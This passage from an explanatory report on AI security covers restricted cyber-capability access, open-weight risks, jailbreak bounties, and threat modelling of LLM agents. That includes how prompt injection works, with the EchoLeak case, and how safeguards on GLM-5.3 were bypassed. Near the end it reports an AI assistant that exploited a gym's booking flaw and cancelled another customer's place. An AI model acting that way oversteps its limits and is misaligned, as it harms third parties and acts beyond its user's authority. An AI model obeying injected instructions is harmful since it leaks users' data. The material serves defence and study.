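Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai made a broader objection when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to organisations selected by a few companies. OpenAI partly agrees. According to SecurityBrief UK, it thinks deciding centrally who may defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate, and wants access to depend on verification, signs of trustworthiness and accountability.

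Verification works well for defenders who applied before they needed help, but not for a company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night and has never heard of the programme. Developers should therefore offer emergency access, with someone on duty who can approve a responder within about an hour and review the use afterwards. Safety researchers also need a way to get access, because their tests look like attacks. Neither case justifies giving everyone the full capability, but a developer that can't serve these people quickly will push them towards models with no restrictions.

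### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The developer can search the examples for harmful content and reject the job if it finds any, which catches a customer who openly uploads instructions for fraud. But harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so the model may be unsafe even if the search finds nothing.

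The developer should also test the customised model, for example by giving it and the original the same harmful requests and comparing how many each refuses. If the original refuses 98% and the customised model 80%, the developer should withhold the customised model, add safety examples to the training and test again. The developer should give the customer both refusal rates.

Classifiers are especially useful here because they run outside the model, so fine-tuning the model does not alter them. Developers should not let ordinary customers switch them off for a customised copy. A customer that needs a less restricted model for security work can go through the verified programme instead.

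### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numerical settings that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits of making weights available. Organisations can keep their data private, adapt the model, and build on a version that no provider can later change or withdraw. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

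A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards described so far. It can't watch users, ban them or force them to keep a classifier running, and it can't recall copies when someone discovers a problem. Users can also often undo refusal training easily. A deployer that downloads the model gains control over its own data but has to provide the classifiers and monitoring itself.

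Developers of open models differ in how much protection they build in. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or risky biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated GLM-5.2's safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed help with developing cyberattacks.

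Z.ai took more care with its successor, screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with safeguards. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in this result. A more basic weakness, which doesn't depend on their figures, is that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak.

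A developer considering an open release should test the model with its safeguards removed and decide whether it would accept anyone having that version. If not, it can keep the weights private or try to reduce the model's dangerous capabilities before release. If it is unsure, it can first offer the model only through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and still withdraw the model. Two weeks of partner testing is a start, but many organisations take much longer than that to install security updates.

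### How much time restricted access buys

A developer that sells a dangerous capability to everyone gives it to attackers on the first day. If the developer restricts access instead, attackers must either defeat the restrictions or wait for an open model with the same capability. The longest head start that restricted access can give defenders is therefore roughly the time open models take to catch up with closed ones.

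*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap for general ability by taking an open model's benchmark score and finding the date a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for cyber ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used simulated company networks to compare a new Chinese open model with Anthropic's restricted model from June.

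| Estimate | Ability | Open model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
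| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| AISI, December 2026 | Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than in general ability, but Raschka's general gap for the best open model is shorter than any of the cyber gaps. Raschka's two figures for Kimi also measure different things. By 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind, but attackers had waited only 64 days for an open model as good as Claude Fable 5.1, because Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. A developer planning a restricted release should use the gap at release. For a cyber capability, it should take that gap from the cyber estimates, which put it at roughly four to seven months.

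Project Glasswing fits this range. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. By late September, Fasano and colleagues believed such models had arrived. By then, the first partners had had about five months with Mythos Preview, and those who joined in June had had less than four. Organisations outside the programme had no access to the model, but they benefited whenever a partner fixed software they used.

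Developers can lengthen defenders' head start somewhat by giving them access to models before public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Access during that period would give defenders extra weeks or months.

A few months is enough to find thousands of flaws, and Anthropic says the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and fix them. Attackers can also learn from the fixes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes that Firefox's makers had published, but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A restricted programme that only finds flaws could leave its partners with a long list of unfixed flaws when the open models arrive. Developers should pay for some of the fixing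 and measure the programme by the number of fixes that have reached users.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) reconsiders the risk in light of a run of critical flaws disclosed in October, which he describes as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the defence is working, because more people are trying to fix the internet. On either reading, the months before an open model catches up are valuable.

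Restrictions should also end when they stop being useful. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws only where other widely available models could not find them, and there are fewer such flaws as open models improve. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42. Once attackers can buy a capability that cheaply, blocking it in a closed model mostly inconveniences defenders. The newest closed models are still ahead, so the capabilities only they have remain worth restricting.

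### Learning about failures

Developers need outsiders to report jailbreaks, and a bounty gives them a reason to do so. Anthropic's first bounty programme, for example, brought in a universal jailbreak. The reward should at least pay for the hours of expert work that a good jailbreak now takes. Developers should also promise in writing not to close the accounts of people who test within the rules, since researchers who fear a ban may keep quiet or publish without warning the developer.

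Developers should offer a separate bounty for prompt injection, because an attack's success depends on both the model and the tools and permissions around it. Testers should attack the product customers use, in dummy accounts with invented data, and earn the reward when they get the agent to leak a file or send a message.

Jailbreak reports vary greatly in importance, and developers have no agreed way of grading them. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. If attackers gain nothing new, the level is 0 regardless of the other three factors.

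Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A report's grade can therefore fall as other tools improve or rise if a secret technique becomes public, so developers should regrade old reports from time to time.

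A shared scale might have given Anthropic and the US government a common measure for the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension in June. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the jailbreak would have scored low for what attackers gained. But Anthropic wrote the scale just after its model had been withdrawn, and any developer benefits when jailbreaks of its models score low. Other companies and governments should help set the scores, and outside evaluators should check some of them.

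Developers should also warn each other. Attacks often carry over from one company's model to another's, as the Gray Swan competition showed, so a company that quietly fixes its own model may leave its competitors' customers exposed. Whoever finds an attack should tell the affected developer first. That developer can test a fix, pass the attack privately to other companies, and publish a summary once they have had time to respond. Since a fix rarely stops an attack completely, developers should keep every reported attack and retest it on each new model.

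### What deployers need to be told

To plan, deployers need attack success rates for the setting in which they will use the model, with and without the developer's extra safeguards, after one attempt and after many. A single safety score is not enough. For Claude Opus 5, a useful entry would say that an adaptive attacker targeting a coding agent with safeguards on succeeded in 0.39% of attempts, and in 28% of scenarios after 200 attempts. The entry should also give the much higher rate for the strongest attacker the developer has tried, so that deployers don't plan on the lower figures alone.

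Developers should list known weaknesses in the same document, in terms a buyer can act on. For example, a company that reads that a model "resists injection less well in text that users paste into the chat" can warn its staff about pasted text. If a second model answers some requests, as Claude Opus 4.8 does for Fable 5.1, the developer should name it and say how often it does so. Developers can disclose all of this without publishing the attacks themselves.

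Deployers also need notice of changes, including changes to the safeguards. Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback and real-world experience, so an agent could suddenly stop working even though the model's name is the same. Developers should announce the date of planned changes in advance and keep the old version available long enough for deployers to repeat their tests. An urgent security fix can't wait, but the developer can announce it the same day and say which kinds of work it may interrupt. Refusals should include a code showing whether a classifier blocked the request, so that the deployer's engineers don't waste time looking for a fault in their own software.

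Many customers will keep a product's default settings. An agent product should therefore start with permission to read only the files the user selects, and without permission to send messages, spend money or delete anything. The customer can add these permissions one at a time. Optional safeguards against injection should be on by default. These defaults will irritate some customers and make demonstrations less impressive, so a developer's sales staff may well oppose them.

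### Checklist for developers

| Change | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|
| Run classifiers on requests and answers for every model, including cheap ones | Testers find one attack that unlocks a whole class of harm, or complaints about refused harmless work keep rising |
| Monitor accounts and block individual abusers | Banned people return under new names, or outsiders discover most of the misuse first |
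| Give dangerous capabilities to verified users | Misuse comes from approved accounts, or small organisations rarely apply |
| Offer an emergency route for incident responders | Responders turn to open models during an attack |
| Test every fine-tuned model before the customer can use it | A customised model in use refuses fewer harmful requests than the original |
| Test open models with safeguards removed before publishing the weights | Outsiders find a dangerous capability that the developer's tests missed |
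| Use the head start from restricted access to get flaws fixed | The list of known flaws grows faster than the number of fixes reaching users |
| Review restrictions whenever a new open model appears | Classifiers still block work that a free model does equally well |
| Pay for reports of jailbreaks and injections, and protect the people who send them | New attacks appear on social media before they reach the developer |
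| Share attacks with other developers | An attack that one company fixed months ago still works on another's model |
| Publish attack success rates by setting, with known weaknesses | Deployers cannot find a figure for their own use |
| Give notice of changes to models and safeguards | Customers learn of a change when their product breaks |
| Start agents with few permissions and all safeguards on | Incidents involve permissions that the customer never chose |

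## Threat modelling a system that contains a language model

Only deployers know what their agents are connected to, so they and their security practitioners have to work out what a failure could do. They can do this by threat modelling, which means studying a system's design to find out how someone could attack it, how it could fail by accident and how bad each failure would be.

Most methods start with a data flow diagram, which shows the programs, data stores and outside parties in a system and the information that passes between them. Practitioners then check the diagram against a list of threats. A common list is Microsoft's STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

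Threat lists written for AI systems still have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three such methods on a real system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Two found prompt injection. None found threats from suppliers' software or "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power to act than is safe. The researchers tested only one system and had to judge which findings belonged in which category. Even so, excessive agency is a serious omission, because a model's power to act largely determines how much damage an injection can do.

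Suppose, for example, that an online retailer wants an agent to handle customer support. The agent reads every email sent to the support address, looks up orders, replies to customers and issues refunds. It also saves a short note on the customer's record so that it can continue the case if the customer writes again. In the first design, it can search the orders of all 400,000 customers, refund any order in full and send email to any address.

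### The procedure

A threat model for such a system takes seven steps:

1. Draw the data flows, from everything the model reads to everything that happens to its output, including how the output appears on someone's screen.
2. Mark every input that an outsider can write to, even if the text reaches the model from a database inside the organisation.
3. List what the model can read, change and send. Go by the permissions the software actually grants, which are often wider than the task needs.
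4. Assume that the model follows an attacker's instructions.
5. Record the worst result for each thing the model can do.
6. Choose controls that limit those results, starting with deterministic ones.
7. Name a person who owns the risk that remains, and write down which changes to the system will require a new review.

The diagram can get large. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a small company's system, and even that had 27 data flows. They concentrated on the flows into and out of the parts that used a language model, which is a sensible place to start.

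OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests looking for an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If an agent prepares payments for a manager to approve, the maximum completed effect on the company's money is a misleading payment request. If the agent can also make the payments, it is the loss of all the money in the account. The manager's approval protects only the money, however. An agent that has read confidential files while preparing a payment may still be able to disclose them some other way, so the threat model needs a separate entry for what the agent can read.

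### The confused deputy

The reason to assume that the model follows the attacker, even though the best models now resist most attacks, is an old security problem called the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request and uses those rights on that person's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install a patch and also to clear the firewall's logs. The agent uses its own rights to delete the logs, which the employee has no right to delete.

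Programmers can fix a confused deputy in ordinary software by making the program check the rights of whoever is asking. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably tell whose request they are carrying out. For this reason, the NCSC article's worst-case rule is to treat the attacker as having direct access to the model's tools. The retailer should therefore ask what a criminal could do while logged in to its order database, refund system and support mailbox.

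This makes the analysis easier as well as safer, because nobody has to predict how an attacker will word an email. The answer changes when the agent gets a new tool, but not when a new model has a lower attack success rate.

The rule ignores probability, though. A real attacker may gain only partial control of the model and may have to guess which tools it has. An organisation that rejected every agent with a bad worst case would reject many useful ones. The rule is best used to find the worst outcomes. The organisation can then use their likelihood to estimate the expected loss and decide whether the task is worth delegating.

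The same list of tools also shows what can happen by accident, since an agent that makes a mistake still can't do anything its permissions don't allow. But accidents and attacks tend to cause different harm. An agent might delete last year's orders by mistake, which a thief would have little reason to do, so the threat model should include outcomes that nobody would profit from.

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. While the support agent is handling one customer's email, it should be able to see only that customer's orders. A stranger who sends it instructions then gains no access they did not already have.

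### Dangerous combinations

A team can recognise some risky designs before diagramming the system. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination lethal because an attacker can put instructions in the content that make the agent send out the data. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

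When an agent can be tricked into leaking private data, vendors usually fix the flaw by blocking the route the data would take out. That protects people who use a finished product, but not those who connect tools from several suppliers, because no supplier has reviewed the combination. Even a single email connector can create the risk, since it may give an agent access to private messages, text from strangers and the ability to send email.

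The trifecta covers only the theft of data. If an attacker persuades the support agent to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition, the retailer loses money without disclosing any data. An agent can also delete records without sending data anywhere.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable method of checking them.

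| Property the design gives up | Meta's example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A coding agent on internal systems that reads only material from approved authors | The agent damages a production system by mistake, or an attacker takes over an approved author's account |
| Sensitive systems and data | A research agent in an isolated browser without the user's logins | The agent reports false findings or sends spam |
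| Changing things or communicating freely | A travel assistant that asks for confirmation before every booking | The user confirms without reading, or follows bad advice |

An agent can also move from one combination to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent researches something on the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to last for the rest of the session, because hostile text from the web may still be in the model's context.

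Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any system that matters is sensitive under the rule, so an agent without access to sensitive systems can make changes only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what a deployer considers sensitive. For example, a retailer that thinks only of personal data might not treat its refund system as sensitive.

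The rule applies only within one session, which leaves another gap. An attacker's email can influence a note that the support agent saves today and reads next week in a new session, perhaps with different permissions. Stored notes should therefore count as untrustworthy input whenever outsiders can influence them. Willison still considers the rule the best practical advice available, and it is a good first filter. Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or cover agents' mistakes.

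### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files, had a flaw that combined all three parts of the trifecta. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question from the employee, confidential data could reach the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the case from published information without reproducing the attack.

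The attack crossed several trust boundaries, the points where information passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. First, a stranger's email entered the same working text as the company's internal documents. Copilot then acted as a confused deputy, using the employee's right to read files for the stranger's benefit. Its answer, which the stranger had influenced, passed to the application that displays answers to employees, and from there the data left the company.

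Microsoft had put a classifier, a link filter and a restriction on outside web content along this path, and the attack got past all three. None of them limited which files Copilot could read. Copilot could not send email by itself, so a threat model that listed only its tools would have missed how the data could leave. The data left when the answer was displayed, so the data flow diagram has to extend to the user's screen.

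INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. When Microsoft and Aim Security made it public on 11 June, there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began removing some links and images from incoming messages, and reportedly gave customers an option to exclude external messages from the material Copilot draws on in certain situations. That option removes the untrusted input, but Copilot may then miss useful information from a supplier.

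A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an attacker obtain data from the same product. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that this time the victim had to click a link. Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its servers, and nobody had reported attacks that used it. Customers could not have prevented either flaw, but they could have limited any damage by reducing what each employee, and therefore Copilot, could read. ThaiCERT recommends reviewing those permissions.

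### The support agent, worked through

The retailer's diagram starts with the email and its attachments, which anyone can write. It also includes the order database, which contains names and delivery instructions that customers typed at checkout. The agent's saved notes are also untrusted inputs, because the agent bases them on emails. The returns policy and the system prompt are the only inputs that come entirely from the retailer's staff.

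A retailer's threat model can easily miss hostile text in a customer's delivery instructions. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, divides a system into eight zones, treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption suits many ordinary programs, but hostile text remains hostile after it has entered a zone. A delivery instruction might enter the database in March and reach the agent in June through a lookup inside the retailer's network. It is therefore safer to record who wrote each piece of text than where it is stored.

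The first design has all three of Meta's properties, in their widest form. The table gives the worst results and a revised design.

| What the agent does | Worst result in the first design | Control | What remains | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up orders | An attacker copies the names, addresses and purchases of 400,000 customers | The customer signs in first, and software then shows the agent only that customer's orders | Someone who has stolen a customer's password sees that customer's orders | Data protection officer |
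| Sends replies | The agent sends stolen data, or a fraudulent message in the retailer's name, to any address | Replies go only to the signed-in customer, and software removes links and images that lead outside the retailer's own site | A customer receives a false promise or an offensive reply | Head of customer support |
| Issues refunds | The agent refunds every recent order | One refund per order, to the original payment method, up to $100 each and $2,000 a day in total; staff decide the rest | Up to $2,000 a day in false refunds | Finance manager |
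| Saves notes | An attacker's instructions influence later conversations | The agent chooses from fixed options and cannot write free text | A note puts a case in the wrong category | Head of customer support |
| Makes ordinary mistakes | The agent refunds hundreds of the wrong orders in one night | The same refund limits; staff check a daily sample, and customers can ask for a person | Wrong decisions within the limits | Head of customer support |
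| Depends on a rented model and outside tools | A supplier's update makes the agent easier to deceive or gives it a new ability | New abilities stay off until someone has reviewed them | A change that the supplier did not announce | IT manager |

The system requires customers to sign in because an attacker can forge the sender's address on an email. This requirement will annoy some customers, and those who can't sign in will still need a person to help them.

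The finance manager should check the refund figure before accepting it. Suppose staff review refunds only on weekday mornings and the daily limit resets at midnight. An attack that begins on Friday evening could use up the limits for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday before anyone looks. The retailer could lose $8,000, four times the amount in the table. It could reduce this loss by setting one limit for the whole weekend or alerting someone whenever the agent reaches its daily limit.

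The revised design still breaks the Rule of Two because the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to the refund system and pays out money without a person's approval. Each of these powers is much narrower than before, but the rule applies however narrow they are. The retailer can either have staff approve every refund or break the rule because it can afford to lose $8,000. Both choices are reasonable, as long as the finance manager knows which one the company has made.

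A table like this is useful only if somebody acts on it. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven developers what would make them adopt threat modelling, their answers included templates, short training sessions, clear ownership and a connection to the system they already use to track their work. These were first impressions, because the developers had read a report on the three methods but had not applied them. The retailer can easily follow the advice by turning each control in the table into a task with a named owner and a due date.

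### Checking for missed threats

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sorts the risks of agents into five categories and gives a scenario for each. The table rephrases the categories as questions for the retailer.

| Category | The agencies' scenario | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool inherits that access and approves payments. | Does any tool let the agent do more than support work requires? |
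| Design and configuration | A support agent checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who controls an outside scheduling component uses them later to reach customer accounts, then billing and refunds. | Does the refund system check every request when it arrives? |
| Behaviour | An update agent deletes security logs because somebody asked it to. | Could the agent meet its targets in a harmful way, for example by refunding everyone to close cases faster? |
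| Structure | Several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, accept each other's false results and pick a malicious tool. | Which other programs act on the agent's output without checking it? |
| Accountability | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can reconstruct which one caused it. | Can staff find out why the agent issued a particular refund? |

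The categories overlap. In the purchasing scenario, the attacker's payments appear in the records under the trusted agent's name, so a privilege problem also becomes an accountability problem. Which category a threat belongs to therefore matters little, as long as somebody has asked all five questions. Even for a company that now has a single agent, the structural question will matter as soon as the warehouse gets one that accepts messages from the support agent.

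Public catalogues give teams more detailed lists of threats to consider. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes separate top ten lists for applications built on language models and for agents. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, which describes how adversaries behave towards AI systems. A team can use OWASP's lists to identify the kinds of weakness in its design and ATLAS to work out what an attacker would try. The healthcare study built its list of attacks from ATLAS, then added entries from OWASP's list for language models and conventional security threats. The method that developers rated highest in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' survey also drew on ATLAS and OWASP material, and it was the only one of the three methods that came with its own software.

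OWASP's list for language models includes "unbounded consumption", which a team looking for theft could easily overlook. For example, if a retailer's support agent answers a customer's automatic holiday reply, the agent and the customer's mailbox could exchange thousands of messages overnight at the retailer's expense. A limit on the number of replies per case prevents this.

The six agencies recommend both catalogues but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models concentrate on weaknesses of the models, so they may not fully cover attacks specific to agents. For complex systems, the agencies also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for dangerous interactions between components as well as faults in single ones. It would be excessive for one support agent, but it suits a company where a dozen agents hand work to each other.

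### Common mistakes

An agent has many inputs besides the chat box, where many teams begin their threat modelling because they can see people typing there. Some of the other inputs are not documents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found a way for another extension installed in the same browser to make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. A threat model that covered only the user's conversation with Claude and the web pages Claude visits would have missed this.

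Another mistake is to count the system prompt as a security boundary. Suppose the retailer writes "never refund more than $100" in the system prompt and nowhere else. The instruction is easy to include and will probably prevent some accidents, but OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense". A team can check any control in its table by asking whether it would still hold if the model ignored the prompt. A refund limit enforced by the payment system would still hold. Passwords don't belong in the system prompt either, because an attacker may get the model to reveal them.

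Teams also tend to approve tools one at a time. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends messages may each be acceptable alone, but together they give an attacker a way to steal the records. OpenAI recommends testing combinations as well as single tools. It also recommends reviewing updates, because an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write.

People can easily mistake permission to use a tool for permission to do everything the tool allows. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire. Renewing it would prevent an interruption to invoice processing, and both the supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits. But the renewal is a contract, and nobody asked the agent to sign one. No attacker is involved, and every technical check would pass. The threat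 model should therefore define the agent's task, so that new commitments can be referred to a person.

Finally, a threat model goes out of date. OpenAI advises a new review whenever an agent gains tools, access to data or autonomy, or moves to a different technical environment. Such changes often look like small improvements. For example, letting the retailer's agent correct delivery addresses will save customers time, but an attacker who controls the agent can then redirect other people's parcels, which the refund limits do not prevent.

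## Deciding which tasks to delegate and when a person must approve

After using a threat model to identify the worst an agent could do, the deployer has to decide whether to give the task to a language model at all, and how much the agent may do before a person reviews its work. Some tasks don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest first considering whether a low-value process could be cut back or dropped, which may be less risky than automating it. Ordinary software is another option, since a fixed rule that sorts invoices by supplier number will never follow instructions hidden in an invoice.

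### Four levels of autonomy

The agencies advise deployers to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards accordingly. One simple way is to give each kind of action one of four levels of autonomy. The examples come from the online retailer's support agent.

| Level | What happens | Suitable actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | The agent writes a draft, and a person carries out the action | Severe harm, hard to undo | Answering a customer who threatens to sue |
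| Act after approval | Software holds the action until a person approves it | Moderate harm, hard to undo | Refunding more than $100 |
| Act and report | The agent acts, and a person checks soon afterwards | Moderate harm, easy to undo | Changing a delivery date |
| Act freely | The agent acts within fixed limits, and staff check a sample | Minor harm | Looking up the signed-in customer's order |

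Reversibility matters most when choosing between approval and a later check, because a later check is useful only if someone can still repair the damage. Staff can restore a deleted file if they have a working backup, but they can't take back a disclosed medical record. The check must also happen early enough for staff to act. The retailer can correct a delivery date only until the parcel leaves the warehouse, so a weekly report would come too late.

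If the agent often gets an action wrong, or its error rate is unknown, the action should move up a row in the table. A low error rate justifies giving the agent more freedom when the risk is accidents than when it is attacks, because attackers can keep trying. Volume also matters, since a wrong label that does minor harm on one customer's record does much more when the agent repeats it 10,000 times.

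The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. An attacker who can deceive an agent about a payment can also convince it that the payment doesn't need approval.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the average cost of failures over a long period. Suppose a British company's agent reads 10,000 outside messages a month, 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and 2% of the hostile ones succeed. That gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks a month, or about one every five months. The table shows what these attacks would cost under different assumptions.

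| Assumption | Successes a month | Loss per success | Expected loss a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.2 | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| A better model halves the success rate | 0.1 | £50,000 | £5,000 |
| A cap limits each loss | 0.2 | £100 | £20 |
| 18% of hostile messages succeed, no cap | 1.8 | £50,000 | £90,000 |
| 18% of hostile messages succeed, with the cap | 1.8 | £100 | £180 |

If the agent saves £6,000 of staff time a month, the original design loses money and the better model barely pays for itself. With the cap, the agent is clearly worth having, even if staff spend some of the saved time on requests above £100. The cap also makes the company less dependent on a guess about its attackers. Even at an 18% success rate, roughly what the stronger attacker achieved against Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent with safeguards, attacks would cost only £180 a month. These figures hold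 only if the cap covers everything one successful attack can do, including repeated payments.

Average losses are misleading when a single loss could be ruinous. Suppose a failure would cost £10 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each month. The expected loss is £10,000 a month, and the chance of the failure happening within five years is about 6%. A large bank could absorb the loss, but a company with £2 million in reserves would go bankrupt. A deployer should therefore first remove any of the model's powers that could cause a loss the deployer would not survive, and compare average losses only for the designs that remain. It should also count harm to other people, such as customers whose records leak, even when it would pay little itself.

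### Whether to use agents for sensitive work

The six agencies are stricter than an expected-loss calculation would require, telling organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". David C asks only whether the system can tolerate the residual risk, but warns that no product will remove it. Both positions are based on the difficulty of knowing the true failure rate. If a hospital underestimates that rate and its records leak, it cannot make them private again.

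The agencies' guidance is not entirely consistent, however, because it also recommends that a person and several agents all approve "high stakes actions", which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy as their confidence and assurance improve. It also described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders, whose work is often sensitive. The low-risk rule therefore makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent limit.

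In a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argue for going much further. They argue that AI already equals or exceeds doctors on several core tasks, and think that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, even those working with AI. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, calls this a bold prediction and urges caution, citing medicine's decades of experience measuring and improving the quality of care. Good results on one measured step, such as naming the right diagnosis, do not guarantee that patients end up healthier. The prediction also concerns the quality of medical decisions, and a model that makes excellent ones could still be open to prompt injection.

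A more modest argument for delegating sensitive work is that the present process also fails. Suppose a clinic receives 2,000 referral letters a month and its staff send 1 in 100 to the wrong department, which delays treatment for 20 patients. If an agent misdirects 1 in 400, it delays treatment for five, so refusing to use it delays treatment for 15 more patients a month. But if the agent can search every patient's record and send email, one attack could expose all those records, which a clerk could not do by misreading a letter. The clinic can get most of the benefit by letting the agent see one letter at a time and choose a department from a fixed list.

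This design breaks the agencies' low-risk rule because the letters are sensitive. It is still justified if the clinic has measured both error rates and limited the harm one failure can cause. An organisation that has done neither should follow the rule, because it has no evidence that the agent would be an improvement.

### The gym booking

Even low-risk tasks can lead to harmful actions. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

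Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. The assistant replied that it had tested whether it could cancel the place of the first person on the list, that the cancellation had gone through, and that Andrew was now third (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). When Andrew asked it to put the other customer back, the assistant said it couldn't, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

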